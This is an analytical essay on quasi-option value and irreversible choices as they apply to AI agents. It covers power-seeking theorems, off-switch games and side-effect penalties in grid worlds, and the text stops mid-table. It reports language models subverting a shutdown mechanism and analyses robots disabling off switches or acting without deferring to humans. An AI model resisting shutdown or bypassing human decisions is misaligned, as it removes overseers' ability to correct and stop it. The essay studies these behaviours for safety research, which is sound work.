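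A larger set of options can therefore be worth more in total while making information worth less. De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, gives the example of a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. Suppose the diner can order a plain starter worth 0 or the house special, which is worth 1 if the cook is good and −1 if not, with equal chance. A reliable review is then worth 0.5. If the diner also orders a dessert, with the same two choices and values, the review is worth 1. But if the diner can have only one course, either a starter or a dessert, and knows that one dessert is worth 2, the review is worth nothing because the diner will order that dessert regardless.

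De Lara proves when one person will value information at least as much as another, whatever the information and the starting beliefs. This happens exactly when the first person in effect faces the second person's problem plus a separate choice, and the payoffs from the two are added together. Adding alternatives to the same choice doesn't guarantee that information will be at least as valuable as before. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, finds that adding an action makes information more valuable only under a particular geometric condition. Because QOV is also a value of information, a larger reachable set is only weak evidence of a larger QOV.

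An agent choosing between positions should consider more than their QOV. If D describes the agent's own beliefs and it will learn its reward function, the value of a position is Vˡ(s), the full average, including the current reward. In the table, the agent should prefer the certain 0.9 to the two uncertain end states, even though learning has value only when it can choose between those two.

### Who is uncertain, and about what

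POWER and QOV can use the same distribution of rewards for different purposes. In POWER, each reward function is a goal the agent might have. The agent knows its goal and acts on it, but an observer may not know the goal. Turner and colleagues mention people about to deploy a system in a known environment without knowing the exact reward it will pursue. In QOV, the agent itself is uncertain about the rewards and expects to learn more about them.

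Suppose a robot in a corridor can enter any of ten rooms, and each door locks behind it. An observer who knows nothing about the robot's goal, and treats the rooms' rewards as independent and uniform, will calculate a POWER of about 0.9 in the corridor and 0.5 in a room. But if the robot knows it has to deliver a parcel to room 7, staying in the corridor has no QOV for it, so it should enter the room even though its POWER will fall.

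Now suppose the robot knows only that one of the ten rooms is right, and that a message will identify it. Delivering to the right room is worth 1 and to any other room 0. The message raises the robot's chance of success from 0.1 to 1, so learning is worth 0.9 before discounting, and the robot should wait unless the loss from delay is very large. If no message is coming, the QOV is zero again, although the corridor, the doors and the observer's calculation have not changed.

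Turner and colleagues prove that in certain environments most reward functions favour keeping options open. Their result is about many possible goals, and it doesn't imply that any particular agent is delaying a decision in order to learn more.

Uncertainty about one's own tastes is closer to QOV. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. They may prefer a ticket valid on either of two trains to a ticket for either one alone. Kreps showed that people who never prefer a smaller set to a larger one containing it can behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. They value a set by adding up the value of its best option under each possible taste, much as POWER does with reward functions. But here the person choosing is the one who is uncertain, and they will know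 their taste when they pick an option.

### What a count of options leaves out

Counting reachable outcomes needs no payoffs or probabilities at all. How well the count tracks value depends on what the outcomes are worth. Suppose an agent can reach n end states with independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and will learn them all before choosing. The chance that every value is below some number x is xⁿ. The expected value of the best is therefore the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is

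1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

An agent that learns nothing gets 1/2 on average whatever n is, so the QOV is n/(n + 1) − 1/2. The last column of the table instead assumes that each end state independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing.

| End states | Expected best, uniform values | QOV, uniform values | Expected best, rare prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.001 |
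| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.409 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.490 | 0.095 |

If values are uniformly distributed, the second end state adds 0.167 to the expected best value, while the eleventh adds less than 0.008. Closing 90 of 100 options therefore reduces the count by 90 per cent but QOV by only about a sixth, whereas closing one of two halves the count and reduces QOV to zero. An analyst who used the count would greatly overestimate the loss from the first decision and underestimate the loss from the second.

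Counting end states works much better when prizes are rare. Going from 10 to 100 end states then multiplies the expected value of the best one by more than nine, because two prizes seldom turn up together. A search for medicines among wild plants may be like this if each species has a small, independent chance of yielding a valuable drug. The number of species saved is then a reasonable measure of the search's expected gain, though not of the forest's other benefits.

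The count also doesn't reflect whether the outcomes' values rise and fall together. Suppose ten outcomes are always worth the same as each other, and zero on average. Learning their value doesn't help an agent choose between them, so the QOV is zero. Now suppose there are two independent outcomes, each worth 1 or −1 with equal chance. An agent that learns both values before choosing can get 1 in three cases out of four and gets −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Choosing without that knowledge yields zero on average, so the QOV is 0.5.

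For two outcomes of this kind with correlation ρ, the QOV is (1 − ρ)/2. It is zero if they always match and 1 if they are always opposite, since one of them is then certain to be good.

The option to refuse every outcome can be the most valuable one an agent has. If the ten matching outcomes are all worth 1 or all worth −1, adding the option to take none of them and get zero raises the QOV from zero to 0.5. Officials might have twenty designs for a dam that differ only in details and would all flood the same valley. They may lose almost nothing by ruling out nineteen of those designs, but if they gave up the option not to build, they could lose the whole value of the biologists' survey.

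### Allowing for events nobody has modelled

One argument for counting options anyway is that every list of outcomes and probabilities is incomplete. In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (1995) distinguish uncertainties an analyst has described from possibilities nobody thought to include. In their example, a plan for ferrying missionaries across a river past cannibals allows for storms and broken oars but fails when the boat springs a leak. They doubt that any analysis can cover every surprise, and suggest studying how plans respond to the uncertainties the analyst has described.

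They also caution against giving a plan extra credit for flexibility that the calculation already includes. One could call an action "brittle" if its result falls far short, on average, of the result of the best choice in hindsight. But that hindsight average is the same whichever action one takes now, so the least brittle action is the one with the highest expected value, which an ordinary analysis would choose anyway. Flexibility in responding to new information is a different property, and the most flexible plan need not have the highest expected value.

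Shachter and Mandelbaum (1996), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, try to allow for uncertainty that a model leaves out by magnifying the uncertainty it includes. They calculate the certain sum that a risk-averse person would accept in place of each plan, then see how that sum falls as they scale up the risk. By their measure, one plan is more flexible than another if its certain sum is higher once the scale is large enough. Suppose one plan averages 10 with a variance of 4, another averages 8 with a variance of 1, and both have normally distributed results. With a risk aversion of 1, the plans are worth 8 and 7.5 before scaling. The order reverses once the scale factor exceeds about 1.33, so the second plan is more flexible.

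On this measure, as with reachable sets, adding an alternative never makes a position less flexible, and some pairs of positions can't be ranked. But a guaranteed payoff always counts as at least as flexible as a gamble the person likes equally well, even if the guarantee leaves no choices. The measure captures protection from bad surprises, whereas QOV comes from being able to respond to news, so a plan can rank high on this measure and have little QOV, or the reverse.

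### Checking a count before using it

A count is most useful when payoffs are unknown and someone has to decide anyway. Some methods for training AI agents use a related idea, relative reachability, to discourage actions that put states out of reach. We can ask four questions to judge whether a count, or a simple measure built on one, is likely to mislead.

1. Are the options of similar value? An outcome that nobody would ever choose adds one to the count and nothing to the value of the position. If one option is clearly better than the rest, news about the others is nearly worthless, as in the example with a certain 0.9.

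2. Do their values move together? Options that will all succeed or all fail for the same reason should count as roughly one. The analyst should check separately whether a way to avoid all of them remains open.

3. Can the agent reach them reliably? Suppose ten options have independent uniform values, but each has only a one in five chance of still being open when the agent wants it, and the agent gets nothing if all have closed. They are worth 0.58 in expectation, less than the 0.67 from two options that are certain to stay open. A long or expensive route to an option also reduces what it contributes.

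4. Will anyone learn which option is best before choosing? Ten options with independent uniform values are worth 0.91 if the agent will learn all the values and 0.5 if it will learn none. If it will learn about only one of them, they are worth 0.625, exactly as much as two options would be with the same news. The other eight matter only if somebody is going to investigate them.

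## Predicting whether an AI agent will avoid irreversible commitments

An AI agent may delete the only copy of a file or sign a binding contract even though waiting would leave it more options. We therefore can't predict whether an agent will try to preserve its options just by counting the outcomes it can reach. Instead, we can ask four questions in order.

1. What is the agent unsure of? If it is certain which outcome is best, it gains nothing by keeping the others open.
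2. Will it learn more before it has to choose? If not, it will face the same odds later.
3. Can it still act on what it learns? News is worthless to an agent that has lost the opportunity, or that will carry out its plan whatever it hears.
4. Whose options does it keep? An agent can protect its own freedom of action by taking away someone else's.

Questions 1 to 3 are the conditions for a positive quasi-option value (QOV), applied to an agent. Question 4 did not arise for officials deciding about a valley on everyone's behalf.

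### Does maximising expected value favour commitment?

In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) argues that AI systems designed to maximise expected value have a structural bias towards irreversible action. The paper is about work that people do entirely on computers but that AI cannot reliably take over, such as planning a cancer patient's treatment. Some of these tasks are hard to automate because their consequences are permanent, as when a judge publishes a sentence or a trader executes a $500 million order. Citing Arrow and Fisher, Li says that standard optimisation treats such a decision as a one-off calculation and gives too little weight to quasi-option value, so the system commits too early.

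The project that costs 1 and pays 0 or 4 is a simple test of this claim. The table shows what three agents would calculate at a discount factor β of 0.9.

| What the agent's calculation includes | Act now | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later choice | 1 | 0 | Act |
| A later choice, but no news | 1 | 0.9 | Act |
| A later choice, after news | 1 | 1.35 | Hold back |

All three agents maximise expected value. Li's claim is true of an agent that compares acting now with never acting, and of one that plans ahead without foreseeing that it will learn, but not of one whose plan accounts for what it will learn. Li also cites Dixit and Pindyck's high threshold for irreversible investment as a contradiction for systems that maximise expected utility, but maximising expected value over plans that include waiting produces that threshold.

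An agent can also make the opposite mistake. If it expects news that never comes, it will hold back and end up with 0.9 instead of 1.

Li adds that optimisation is the wrong approach when the loss from an error is unbounded. Optimisation can handle a large but finite loss, which makes information that would prevent it more valuable. If the loss had no limit, the expected value might not exist and the agent would need another rule, but neither the court sentence nor the trade seems to be such a case.

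Uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves as if the average reward function were the true one. Like the agent in the middle row, it will commit as readily as an agent that is sure of its goal. The same may happen if developers train an agent only on tasks that end before any new information arrives, since the agent would never experience the benefit of waiting.

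### What the power-seeking theorem proves

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal might use Turner and colleagues' theorem that, in certain environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

Suppose an agent can take action A or action B. As Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the theorem, it has two conditions:

- The possible futures after A include a copy of the possible futures after B. A future here is a plan's list of discounted visits, and a copy is the same list with some pairs of states swapped.
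- The agent can reach the states that follow A and B only by taking A or B now.

If both conditions hold, A is optimal at least as often as B for "most" reward functions, whatever the discount factor. Here, "most" means that if you reassign any reward function's rewards to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour A over B as favour B over A. The theorem extends this to observers who are unsure which of several reward functions the agent has.

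For example, suppose one button shuts the agent down for good, and another sends it to a room where it can stay or move on to a second room. One of these three end points gives a reward of 1, and the other two give 0. The agent should press the shutdown button only if the reward is on shutdown, so it should go to the room in two of the three possible cases.

In a related result, Turner and colleagues show that for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, most reward functions favour moving towards the larger set of final states. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post in which Turner explains the results informally, applies this to noughts and crosses, with rewards assigned at random to the final positions instead of to winning. At one point in the game, five moves end it immediately and a sixth leaves five further endings open. For an agent that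 cares enough about the future, the sixth move has a 50 per cent chance of being best and each of the others has a 10 per cent chance.

Having more options does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. The post describes an environment in which one path leads to a dead end and the other leaves one more choice. For rewards drawn from a particular skewed distribution, the dead end is best about 91 per cent of the time. Which action is likely to be optimal also depends on the agent's abilities. Most people who want to reach a random place on Earth should start by going to the nearest airport, but not someone whose private jet can take off from anywhere.

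### How strong is the tendency?

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a weaker tendency. Gallow models an agent with random desires. Every outcome has the same expected value, and how much the agent values one outcome is independent of how much it values the rest. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two one-off actions, whatever they lead to.

An agent that can choose again later is biased toward waiting. Suppose it must end up with one of five prizes, and each day it can take that day's prize or wait. It has a one in five chance of liking the first prize best, so it will wait four times out of five, provided it doesn't mind the delay.

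Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. The value of an action with many possible results is an average of their values, and averages are less extreme than single values. Such an action is therefore less likely to be either the best or the worst one available.

These two biases can conflict, because waiting often makes the outcome less certain. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed prize now or wait and choose between two others, and that the values of all outcomes are independent and normally distributed. If the later prizes are also guaranteed, the agent will wait 67 per cent of the time. If each is a lottery with four equally likely results, it will wait only 60 per cent of the time.

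A preference for more choices is also different from a preference for survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to many more choices.

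Gallow stresses that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that agents seek power. If an agent can bring about everything from one position that it could from another, and more, then an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the first. It may even give something up or take a risk to get there. But this prediction covers only some choices because, as Tarsney also proved, no ranking covers every pair of positions.

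This gap matters less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want that power, unless it already expected to do well or gaining the power had very large downsides. Tarsney thinks the theory may predict little in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

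### From keeping options to taking power

Turner and colleagues go beyond their theorem and conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents. Thorstad objects that they give no detailed argument for this conjecture. Money helps with almost any goal, but most people don't rob banks, because they also care about fairness, the law and other people. To show that AI agents would disempower humanity, one would have to show both that they want power and that they care very little about what happens to people.

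Thorstad also objects that the theorem assumes almost nothing about who designs the agent. It counts every way of reassigning rewards to states, but designers don't choose among these at random. A company that builds a delivery robot will reward it for delivering parcels, and most rearrangements of that reward would produce robots that nobody would build. This seems to be the most serious objection to using the theorem to predict what a particular agent will do. The theorem is more relevant if training often produces goals that designers did not intend, but it does not establish how often that happens.

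Turner also came to doubt the theorem's relevance, and in May 2023 added a note to the post calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Turner wrote that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, developers use rewards to adjust a system during training, and as Thorstad also points out, the trained system need not pursue what they rewarded. Turner's later work dropped the assumption that agents act optimally.

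The theorem's mathematics still holds, but these criticisms make it a poor basis for predicting that a particular AI agent will avoid irreversible actions or will seize resources. If we know something about the agent's goal and what it expects to learn, we should use that instead.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what the human wants. The robot can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to decide. The human knows whether U is positive or negative.

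If the robot waits, the human will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative. The result is always the larger of U and 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot decides alone, it can only compare the average value of acting with 0, so it gets max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ has the same form as QOV in the two-date model, Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), with U in place of the value of acting later and 0 as the value of never acting. The same proof shows that Δ cannot be negative. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

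Suppose U is either +4 or −3 with equal chance. Acting at once is worth 0.5, switching off is worth 0 and deferring is worth 2, so Δ is 1.5. Like QOV, Δ is the smaller of the expected loss avoided (1.5) and the expected gain made possible (2).

In the game, asking takes no time. If the answer took one period to arrive, deferring would be worth 2β, and the robot should still ask as long as β was above 0.25.

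### When the human makes mistakes

The human's decision is useful to the robot only because it depends on U. If the human in the example decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 0.25, less than acting at once.

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever U is. Deferring is then worth

½ × 4 × (1 − e) − ½ × 3 × e = 2 − 3.5e.

This is more than 0.5 if e is below 3/7, so the robot should defer even to a human who is wrong 40 per cent of the time. But a more confident robot should defer only to a human who makes far fewer mistakes, as the table shows.

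| Robot's probability that U is +4, not −3 | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 | 43% |
| 90% | 3.30 | 3.60 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 3.93 | 3.96 | 0.8% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows the action, π′(U) its slope, and C the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Then

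Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The σ² term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decision depends on U. The |μ| term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. When μ is large and the human's decisions are unreliable, the robot should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch.

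Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues (2025) rework the game for a robot that learns what a human wants from the human's choices. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will stay under supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about the human's preferences. Standard neural networks don't track this uncertainty, because they predict a single value for each option. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that people who have to choose between options they cannot compare will seem irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently next time. Developers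 of large language models often collect preferences by making people choose which of two answers is better.

### When deference fails

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that a small chance of error can be enough to make a robot act without asking. In its example, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is accurate. But the robot might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer will misrepresent what she wants, the robot should book without asking.

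The robot still values information in this example. Neth points out that a robot that defers must do what Alice says, not just listen to her. If the robot could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would never lose by listening, but at an error rate of 2 per cent it would book the hotel whatever she said. A designer who wants the robot to defer therefore cannot rely on its interest in learning.

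The game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. Neth argues that designers face a similar problem with the game, because whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, and those may be just as hard to get right.

Some agents may not value free information. The proof that information is never harmful assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse information because it might be misled. An agent that doubts its own ability to update may also refuse, and no computer can update exactly in every case.

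Whether a robot defers to a human before taking an irreversible action depends largely on whether it recognises how much harm the action could do. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that an action is worth +4, but sees a 1 per cent chance of a permanent loss of 300. It should defer unless the human is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time. With a possible loss of only 3, that threshold is 0.8 per cent. In Neth's example, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident that people won't mind, it may give too little weight to that permanent loss and go ahead without asking.

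*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an AI assistant may have reason not to defer to a human, even if the human never makes a mistake given the information they have. In its example, a human asks an assistant to delete some files, and the assistant writes code to do this. Only the human knows the computer's operating system version, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. Each combination is equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code.

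| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human will allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and the average result rises to 1.75.

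Garber and colleagues find that the assistant can defer less when the human is better informed. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask when the human knows only the first digit of the version number, but should run one type of code without asking when the human knows the whole number. If the assistant can tell the human everything it knows, it can always defer without loss, but limited communication can make it defer less.

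In these games the assistant acts without deferring because doing so gives the human a better result on average. That is reassuring only if the payoffs include everything the human cares about. If they leave out how much the human values being asked, for example, the assistant will ask less often than the human would like.

All these games involve a single decision. Mayer (2024), in *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, simulated robots that helped a human whose goal could move from place to place. The robots could take irreversible actions, which removed routes between places. When the human acted at random or only approximately optimally, the robots took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often, even though a moving goal would seem to be a reason to preserve routes. When the human acted optimally, the robots rarely took any.

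This may be because information about a moving goal soon goes out of date, so a robot gains less from staying free to act on it. The games had only two or four places, so they show that this can happen but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

### Whose options does the agent keep?

Even an agent that always values keeping its options open may be dangerous, because it might not preserve other people's options. The table gives some examples.

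| What the agent does | Its own options | Other people's options |
|---|---|---|
| Lets people switch it off | Lost, unless they restart it | Kept |
| Disables its off switch | Kept | They can no longer stop it |
| Permanently reserves every site it might need | Kept | They can no longer use those sites |
| Waits for a survey before building a dam | Kept | Kept |

The power-seeking models usually represent shutdown as permanent, which is why most reward functions favour avoiding it. In reality, people can often restart a machine, even if it can't restart itself. Shutdown only delays an agent that will be restarted with the same goal, but the agent may have more reason to resist if people intend to change its goal first. Gallow argues that, in many simple decisions, an agent with random desires is more likely to keep those desires than to change them, because with different desires it would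 later make choices that it now has no reason to want.

Suppose an agent needs one of two building sites and will learn next week which one is suitable. Reserving both sites raises its chance of success from one half to certainty. If success is worth 1, the quasi-option value of keeping both sites available is 0.5, ignoring the delay. But if these are the last two sites in a town and the reservations are permanent, the agent has kept its own choice open by making an irreversible commitment for the residents, who lose both sites. Its calculation is correct for its own reward function, just as a firm's can be when it ignores the harm it does to others.

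The robot in the off-switch game behaves better because it measures outcomes by what they are worth to the human and because the human makes the final decision. The first reason may not be enough on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the +4 or −3 example, a robot that could learn U without help would get 2 by doing this, but only 1.65 by deferring to a human who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The robot would still benefit from waiting for information, but the human could no longer stop it.

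Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a language model had three tasks to complete and received a warning that it would be shut down when it started the next one. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes actively subverted the shutdown mechanism. The goal of finishing the remaining tasks would be enough to explain this, since even an agent with one fixed task and no QOV can resist being switched off. The result therefore doesn't show that the models valued open options in general.

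It is also unclear whether an agent that values its own options would want to remove people's. Gallow notes that a world without people might offer an agent fewer choices, because dealing with others creates many decisions. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will accept any topping another suggests, any of them can determine the topping. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot stop it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power for oneself also means taking it from others.

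## Building and testing AI agents that avoid irreversible actions

Developers who want a cautious agent can give it a reward function that penalizes irreversible changes, rather than rely on its goal to make it cautious. Several researchers tried this in small simulated worlds between 2018 and 2020. Researchers working on LLM agents (large language models that carry out tasks using tools such as files, code and web services) now more often classify and check individual actions.

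### Penalising the loss of the starting state

A reward function that pays an agent for carrying a box across a room gives it no reason to walk around a vase. Researchers call the broken vase a side effect. Nobody can list every side effect in advance, so they looked for a general penalty. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − λ × d,

where d measures how far the world is from some baseline state and λ is the weight on the penalty.

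The simplest baseline is the starting state, with d measuring how hard it is to get back there. Let

reach(x, y) = max E[βᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from state x to state y and the maximum is over the agent's policies. This is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is d = 1 − reach(current state, starting state).

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why this goes wrong. Other people's irreversible actions also make the starting state unreachable, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. In one of their test worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent, on its way to a goal, can take the dish off the belt. Doing so would preserve more of the starting state because the customer couldn't eat the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior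 interference.

The penalty also stops growing once the starting state is lost for good, so it is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. In another test world, a box blocks the agent's path. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck forever, and a slightly longer route pushes it to a spot where it can still be moved. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, so both incur the full penalty and the agent takes the short one.

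In the sushi experiment, this insensitivity hid the interference problem. The starting state became unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always the same and the agent left the dish alone. It took the dish only when the researchers kept the starting state as the baseline but used a penalty that grew with the size of the loss.

Penalizing irreversible actions is better than banning them, because a ban would prevent the agent from doing tasks that require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty, a large enough reward can still justify an irreversible step, just as a sufficiently valuable dam is worth building at once.

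### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues proposed counting every state that the agent's actions make harder to reach. If s is the current state, b the baseline state and n the number of states, the penalty is

d = (1/n) × Σ max{reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0},

where the sum is over all states y. Pushing the box into the corner now costs more, because it rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else.

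The baseline also had to change. Suppose b is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, the rescue counts as a deviation from b, because the vase breaks in b. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which the researchers call offsetting.

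The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent pays for the rescue once, when it earns the reward. To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will break it two steps later, the researchers project both states forward with the agent idle. They replace reach(s, y) with

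(1 − β) × Σ βᵏ reach(sₖ, y),

where sₖ is the state after k idle steps and the sum is over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. They do the same for b.

With this baseline, agents using relative reachability avoided interference, offsetting and getting the box stuck. The researchers gave each agent 10,000 practice episodes and repeated each experiment 20 times. However, they chose the weight λ separately for each world, using whichever of eight values scored best on a measure of what the designer really wanted. A developer who had that measure could reward the agent for it directly. The experiments therefore show that a good weight exists, but they don't show that a developer could find it without that measure.

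Relative reachability can also undercount further damage. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, each intact or broken, and ignore discounting and the agent's position. Breaking one vase rules out half of the room's possible states, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. The total penalty for breaking all 100 is just under twice the penalty for breaking one, because the measure counts arrangements of the whole room instead of individual vases.

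### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses the possibility that designers will specify the wrong reward function and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs to pursue the corrected reward. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation, penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

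Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected total of discounted rewards that the agent could get under the i-th auxiliary reward function after taking action a in state s. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task. This method introduced the stepwise comparison with doing nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues adopted in a revision of their paper.

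The absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. This matters if people are about to switch the agent off, because disabling the switch would leave the agent able to achieve far more than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would not count this gain.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. The table shows which agents avoided each side effect.

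| Agent | Box stuck in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a delivery to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Avoided | Avoided |
| Relative reachability, original baseline | Avoided | Avoided | Failed | Failed | Avoided |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Avoided | Avoided | Failed | Avoided | Avoided |
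| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Avoided | Avoided | Failed | Avoided | Failed |
| Attainable utility, full method | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so the table is mainly evidence about those two choices.

The off-switch result also depends on the agent looking far enough ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and β is 0.996, so staying on forever is worth 250. An agent that does nothing for one step could still disable the switch at the next, so the formula values doing nothing at 249, and the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1. A version of the agent without a model of its world failed the test for this reason. The successful version could simulate doing nothing for several steps,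 by which time it would be off.

A penalty can also make an agent useless. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is greater than 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

Five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects in the box world. Turner and colleagues suggest that this is because goals overlap. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. With a single random auxiliary function, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

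### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a simpler reason for avoiding side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Their agent receives an additional reward of

λ × D × Σ Fᵢ Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[βᴺ].

Here Fᵢ is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i, and N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach it. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − β before that. The researchers made every state equally likely to be the next goal. Penalising the loss of the starting state is the special case in which the only possible future task is to return there.

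This reward again gives the agent an incentive to interfere, because it could do more future tasks involving the sushi if nobody ate it. The researchers therefore let N be the larger of two numbers, the steps to the goal from the agent's current state and the steps to the goal from the state it would be in if it had done nothing. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the second number is infinite for tasks involving the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. The researchers proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events, where the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability. In their grid-world tests, the method avoided both side effects and interference.

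Here the researchers used the do-nothing baseline from the start of the task and argued against the stepwise version. Suppose an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. The baseline from the start does, but it also led to offsetting in the example of the rescued vase. Doing nothing can itself be a poor standard. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so measured against that baseline the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

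### Comparing the penalties with quasi-option value

The future-task reward, much like POWER, averages the best the agent could do on each possible task, so it assumes the agent will know its task before it has to act. Quasi-option value (QOV) subtracts from that average what the agent could achieve with the best single plan without ever learning its task.

Suppose a storeroom contains ten objects. Tomorrow a person will want one of them, and bringing the right one is worth 1. Today the agent must take one of two routes through the room. Route A breaks one object, which has a 40 per cent chance of being the one wanted. Route B breaks five objects, each with a 2 per cent chance. The other four objects have a 12.5 per cent chance each. The table shows the expected loss from each route, ignoring discounting.

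| How the agent calculates the loss | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| All ten objects equally likely | 0.10 | 0.50 |
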